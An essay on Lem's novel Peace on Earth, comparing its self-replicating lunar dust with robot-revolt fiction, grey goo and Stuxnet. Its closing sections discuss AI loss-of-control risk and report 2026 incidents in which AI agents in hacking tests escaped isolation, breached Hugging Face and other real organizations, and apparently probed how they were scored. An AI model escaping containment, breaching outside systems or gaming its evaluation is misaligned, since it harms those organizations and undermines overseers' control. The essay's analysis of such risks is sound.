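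The public is right to distrust that figure. To calculate it, the Agency would need either a record of similar cases or a way to predict how the weapons develop, and its director admits that prediction is impossible. But the tremors are poor evidence too. The sectors are supposed to hold real battles, which would shake the ground whether or not anyone is conspiring. The Moon also has natural quakes. Seismometers left by the Apollo astronauts recorded thousands of events up to 1977, and many of the deep ones recurred monthly as the pull of the Earth's gravity changed.

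The Agency finally gets permission to inspect the Moon. Its probes vanish without sending a signal. Armoured landers with television cameras come down exactly on target but never send a picture. Newspapers urge governments to bomb the Moon with hydrogen bombs as a precaution, although this would mean building missiles and warheads again and ending the disarmament that the treaty achieved. The Agency sends Tichy instead.

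### Scouts that shoot themselves

Tichy is supposed to stay in orbit and explore the Moon through remotes, machine bodies that he feels as his own. He cannot control them from Earth because a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, and a remote that reacted so late would fall over.

Two pilots operated armed remotes on the Moon before Tichy. The first pilot's remote had taken fewer than a hundred steps across an empty plain when a robot at least twice its size appeared beside it and fired. The second pilot sent a pair, one walking a hundred metres behind the other, under a cloud of cameras no bigger than flies. He remembers two squat, humpbacked robots that fired before he could pull the trigger. The film shows only his remotes raising their guns, firing at nothing, and blowing apart.

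The film contains one good clue. The answering beams struck a ten-millionth of a second after the remotes fired. In that time light travels

3 × 10⁸ m/s × 10⁻⁷ s = 30 metres,

so if the remotes' own beams had gone out and come back, whatever returned them stood about 15 metres away. Nobody at the Agency draws this conclusion, and Tichy has to find the answer by landing on it. As his first remote descends into the crater Flamsteed, a second figure in the same white suit comes down next to it, with the same number on its chest. It lifts its left arm when he lifts his right. He reaches out, and his hand goes straight through it.

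The figure is his reflection in a mirror with no visible edge. The mirror can enlarge and distort, which explains the giants and the humpbacks. When an armed scout draws its gun, it sees a stranger draw at the same moment, shoots first to save its mission, and is hit by its own shot. Tichy survives because the planners noticed that weapons had not helped the earlier scouts and sent him unarmed.

The mirror is physically doubtful. The beams that destroyed the remotes were redder than the ones the remotes had fired, and Tichy supposes that the surface absorbed some of the energy and gave back the rest as visible light. Some real materials do this, such as the coating inside a fluorescent lamp, which turns ultraviolet light into white light. But the coating scatters that light in every direction, so it could not aim a beam back at the shooter. It is also hard to see how a surface could reflect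 a laser and let a hand pass through.

The logic of the trap is better. The mirror needs no weapon, and it doesn't have to tell friend from foe because a visitor who doesn't shoot isn't harmed. It works only against an enemy who treats a drawn gun as proof of hostile intent, and Lem thought both blocs had come to build their missiles by reasoning the same way.

### Behind the stage sets

The next trap is a naked blonde woman with a bunch of flowers, who strolls across the crater while something melts the cameras above Tichy, so that his controllers on Earth see nothing. He works out that the machines must have learned about men from the Earth's television broadcasts. He may die if he approaches her, but if he reports her, the controllers will think he has gone mad and call off the landing. He throws a stone through her, and she disappears.

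This is the cleverest thing he meets, since it attacks the witness's credibility and leaves the witness alive. Most of what follows is much cruder:

- A few minutes later a simple spring trap grips his boot and explodes, destroying the remote.
- On the second landing he finds stones that heal when he breaks them, and a ruined village where somebody has tested a nuclear weapon on dummies shaped roughly like people. One charred dummy still begs "my brother" for help over the radio and then orders him to drop his weapon. It falls silent whenever his shadow covers it.
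- Near the village a robot in something like a uniform embraces him, talks about peace and motherhood, nails him to the ground and cuts him open. Tichy blows up the remote so that the robots can't study it.
- On the third landing, robots shaped like lizards storm a mirrored fortress that melts them. A huge mechanical spider shakes the fortress to pieces and then dies itself, and no side is left to claim the victory.

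The affectionate robot is Lem's most obvious joke about peace talks, but these scenes also bear on his argument about evolution. Decades of competition have not steadily improved the weapons. Many seem to belong to abandoned lines of development, and some are only wreckage with part of a program still running.

The Agency was sure only that the borders held, but in the Japanese sector Tichy discovers that they have failed as well. He passes polite warning signs in twenty languages and enters an underground hall, where a computer several storeys high has been smashed from below. A robot asleep in the rubble jumps up and reports that its mission is a success. Tichy guesses that the attackers tunnelled under the border, apparently undetected by the Agency's sensors.

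It is unclear how far to trust this account. Professor Shapiro, a neurologist who advises the Agency, later tells Tichy that three more scouts went to the Moon after him and had completely different experiences. Shapiro suspects that the Moon staged what they saw, and that Tichy saw past the staging, at least in part.

### The dust

Tichy gets so far because of his last remote, which Lax-Gugliborc offered to hold back. It consists of about thirty billion grains that can join into a centaur, drift apart into a cloud, and pass through a keyhole. Tichy's memory has a gap after the Japanese sector, and the right half of his brain later fills in part of it in Morse code. It says that from the ship they saw the remote go on changing shape although nobody was controlling it. Tichy then put on a spacesuit, landed in person, collapsed when the beam cut his brain in two, and flew home. A fine powder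 like talcum covered his suit and would not wipe off his hands.

Tichy breathes in the powder while taking off his suit, and investigators later find it everywhere he has stayed. This part of the story is quite realistic. Moon dust stuck to the Apollo astronauts' suits and got into their cabins, and in 1972 Harrison Schmitt of Apollo 17 had what he called lunar hay fever after breathing it in. NASA worried about bringing back microbes and kept the crew of Apollo 11 in quarantine until 21 days after they left the Moon. But the crew had already opened their capsule's hatch in the Pacific, and the historian Dagomar Degroot showed in 2023 that the quarantine laboratory also leaked, although there were no microbes to escape.

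Kramer, a spy who poses as a depressed millionaire in the asylum where Tichy hides, explains what the powder is. The weapons and programs on the Moon destroyed each other, and then processes no one on Earth had foreseen began in the wreckage. The powder is made of silicon polymers, which are long chain molecules, and scientists regard it as the beginning of nonliving organisms. The winner of the lunar contest is thus something tiny that could copy itself when the designed machines had worn each other out, not a nation's weapon or the ultimate weapon that the Agency's director hoped for. The word "cancer" fits better than the public knew, because a tumour's cells multiply where others don't, without conspiring against anyone.

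The dust, which Kramer thinks will be harmless for centuries at least, destroys computer programs on Earth, and with them a civilization that can no longer do without computers. Lem prepares for this in the asylum chapters, where a young ethnologist describes how people have let their skills decay. Illiteracy has spread, especially since thumbprints replaced signatures on cheques, machines do the work of doctors and dentists, and most rich countries have abolished compulsory schooling. The last chapter is called "Da Capo", the musical instruction to go back to the beginning. The *New York Times* reviewer on Lem.pl kept the ending secret but hinted that things work out for the best, "if that is what it can be called".

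The weak step in Lem's plot is that one kind of dust could ruin every computer. A computer virus usually works on one operating system and fails on others. In 1988, a year after the Polish edition, the American student Robert Morris released a program that spread through perhaps a tenth of the machines then on the internet, but it could infect only two types. Lem's dust would need to work on many more types, and its ancestors had evolved against lunar machines. Those machines did descend from computers that people had built, which makes the idea somewhat more plausible.

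### Whether anyone planned it

Several characters suspect a plan. Shapiro points out that Tichy's return suited the Moon perfectly. Had he died there, the Security Council would have stopped sending scouts and voted to neutralize the Moon with a new and very expensive technology. Had he come back with a full report, people on Earth would have known what was there. Instead he came back alive and knowing almost nothing. His right half is certain that somebody cut his brain for this purpose.

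The two halves then theorize that the process that had started on the Moon got hold of the last remote, which could also scatter and reassemble, and combined with it. If they are right, people on Earth supplied part of what destroyed their computers, and Tichy did so after the remote's inventor, Lax-Gugliborc, had warned him. Lax-Gugliborc had spoken only of the political damage that news from the Moon could do, but the right half takes his reluctance as a sign that he feared more.

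Shapiro also casts suspicion on the governments, each of which secretly wrote the first programs for its own sector. After a few decades, he says, only a program's authors could tell whether it had gone wrong by accident or by design. This makes it almost impossible to assign blame, since no government would admit to having broken the treaty.

But a plan needs a planner, and by the end of the book Lax-Gugliborc denies that the contest produced any intelligence. Selection could explain part of the result without one. The lunar dust that reaches the Earth is the kind that clings to a visitor and survives the journey, just as burrs that catch on fur get carried to new ground. Selection doesn't explain as easily why a beam would cut a man's brain at exactly the right moment. Lem seems to want his readers to be drawn to the idea of a conspiracy, because everybody around Tichy is.

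### A witness in two halves

The operation that Tichy suffers is a real one, in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of some 200 million fibres between the halves of the brain, to keep severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Roger Sperry won a Nobel Prize in 1981, three years before Lem finished the novel, for showing how the operation affects patients. If a word or picture reaches only the right half, the patient usually cannot name it, because speech depends on the left half, but the left hand can pick out the matching object. Lem had read the literature, and Tichy recommends *The Bisected Brain* (1970) by Sperry's student Michael Gazzaniga, whose name the English edition misspells.

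Tichy's left hand throws away ties it dislikes, pinches blondes and steals his wallet after his left foot distracts him by knocking against something hard. This is exaggerated, but some patients did report one hand undoing what the other had just done. The memory loss is less plausible. Tichy explains that the cut wipes out recent memories before they become permanent. That might account for a gap of minutes or hours, but not for one half of the brain keeping what the other lost.

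The injury helps the plot by making Tichy a witness whom nobody can properly question. Shapiro warns him that his written account mixes truth with details his brain made up to fill gaps. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux observed this kind of invention in a patient in the 1970s. They showed the left half of his brain a chicken claw and the right half a snowy scene, and his left hand chose a picture of a shovel. When they asked why, he answered at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled speech had not received the image of the snow, so he made up a reason and believed it.

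The law doesn't help either. Tichy's doctor at the asylum, Dr. House, explains that a court could order an examination of the right half only if it were independent enough to have something to tell. But nobody can find out how independent it is without examining it, which requires Tichy's consent. Kramer adds that a result would settle nothing, because nobody could check whether the examiners were telling the truth. Culture.pl's critic concludes that the people around Tichy treat him as little more than a hard drive whose code they can't crack, and that this is probably why both his enemies and his employers let him live.

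Readers can also take the divided brain as an image of a world divided into two blocs, and Tichy's language supports this reading. He speaks of reaching a compromise with "the opposition", of armistices, and of a body that "falls into two enemy camps". The two halves share one stomach and one headache, as the blocs shared one planet. They also make peace by finding a common code and trading what each knows, which the governments never manage. The image fits less well in other respects. The superpowers were roughly equal rivals, while one half of Tichy can speak and the other has to kick. Tichy also did not choose to have the connection between his halves cut, whereas the governments deliberately cut themselves off when they agreed to know nothing about the Moon.

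### Harm without hatred

The idea behind the ending can be put as four steps:

1. People set up a contest between machines and seal it off.
2. The contest produces something that nobody ordered.
3. Something or someone carries it out through a gap in the seal.
4. It does harm outside merely by continuing to do what let it survive inside.

None of the steps requires the machines to want anything. In the classic robot revolt, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers resent serving people they consider inferior, issue a manifesto and kill almost everybody. It would at least make sense to offer them peace, but Lem's dust has nobody to receive an offer.

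Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953) is much closer to Lem. After a nuclear war between the United Nations and the Soviet Union, underground factories build small killing robots called claws and improve them without human help. The newest models look like people, such as a wounded soldier or a boy with a teddy bear, and soldiers take them into their bunkers out of pity. The hero, Major Hendricks, gives the only rocket to a woman who turns out to be another model, and she leaves for the United Nations base on the Moon.

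Dick and Lem both write about weapons that evolve unseen and a decent man who helps them through the barrier, but Dick's weapons travel from Earth to the Moon and Lem's from the Moon to Earth. Dick's machines still do the job people gave them, hunting and killing soldiers, except that they no longer spare their own side. They also lie to get aboard the ship. The closest thing to them in Lem is the robot that calls Tichy a friend while cutting him open, and it belongs to the lines of weapons that lose out.

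In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines of molecular size that could build copies of themselves. If one made a copy in a thousand seconds, and each copy did the same, ten hours would be enough for 36 doublings, or

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of material. Drexler's concern was that tough replicators, able to feed on almost anything, might get loose and reduce all life to dust. People call this the "grey goo" problem.

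Like Lem's dust, Drexler's replicators do damage by multiplying, without hostile intent. But grey goo has to consume the living world, which takes energy and gives off heat. Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that replicators slow enough to avoid obvious warming would need about twenty months to do this. Lem's dust only has to corrupt information. If one speck per computer were enough, a single speck would need only thirty doublings to produce enough for a billion computers, and all that dust would weigh almost nothing. It would probably spend more time travelling than multiplying.

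Drexler also proposed a sealed laboratory for such work. Researchers could get information out of it but never a device, and a built-in charge would destroy the contents if anyone broke in. Lem's treaty does the reverse by letting no information out, so when something does leave, nobody recognizes it. Drexler later came to think that accidents were not the main danger. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful molecular factories don't need to contain anything that could survive outside, so a runaway replicator would have to be built deliberately.

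| Work | What drives the machines | How they reach their victims | What they destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | resentment | they already live among people | nearly all people |
| "Second Variety" | the order to kill soldiers | by passing for people in need | soldiers of both sides |
| *Engines of Creation* | copying | through an accident or misuse | living things |
| *Peace on Earth* | copying | on a returning scout | computer programs |

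A milder real case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. The plant had no connection to the internet, so the program probably got in on a portable drive. It then spread to about 100,000 computers around the world, where researchers found it in 2010. It did little harm there because its makers had written it to attack only one arrangement of machinery, whereas Lem's dust has no makers who could have set such a limit.

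### How likely loss of control is

In February, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other experts published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with the support of some thirty governments. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The dust would meet the second half of the definition, but it is not a general-purpose AI system and can neither plan nor deceive.

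The experts mostly worry about systems that can do both. They think the danger depends on whether AI systems acquire the abilities to escape oversight, whether they would use them, and whether people put them in places where they could. In Lem's story, the danger doesn't require the first two conditions, only copying and an opportunity.

The experts give no single probability for loss of control. Some think it implausible, others think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. They agree that the systems of early 2026 showed some of the relevant abilities but not enough of them. Their answer is less reassuring than the Agency's one in two hundred million, but more honest, since nobody has past cases from which to calculate a rate.

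A distinction in the previous edition, of January 2025, suits Lem better. In active loss of control, AI systems work against the people in charge, while in passive loss of control people stop supervising them, perhaps because the systems are too complicated or because competitors are in a hurry. The governments in the novel go further and sign a treaty that forbids supervision, so they lose control decades before the dust arrives.

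### Tests that leaked

Several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of their tests in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during tests with faulty settings, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

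These cases match Lem's four steps surprisingly well up to a point. Engineers had sealed off a contest, the seal had a gap, and the harm came from agents that were pursuing what the contest rewarded and showed no sign of hatred for anyone. But the agents got out using the skills the test was meant to measure, while the dust got out by sticking to a suit. The agents also worked together, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files that investigators could read afterwards, and they depended on computers that their owners could switch off. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and four days later OpenAI traced it to its own agents and moved to contain them. The people in the novel cannot switch the dust off, and they learn what Tichy brought home only when their computers fail.
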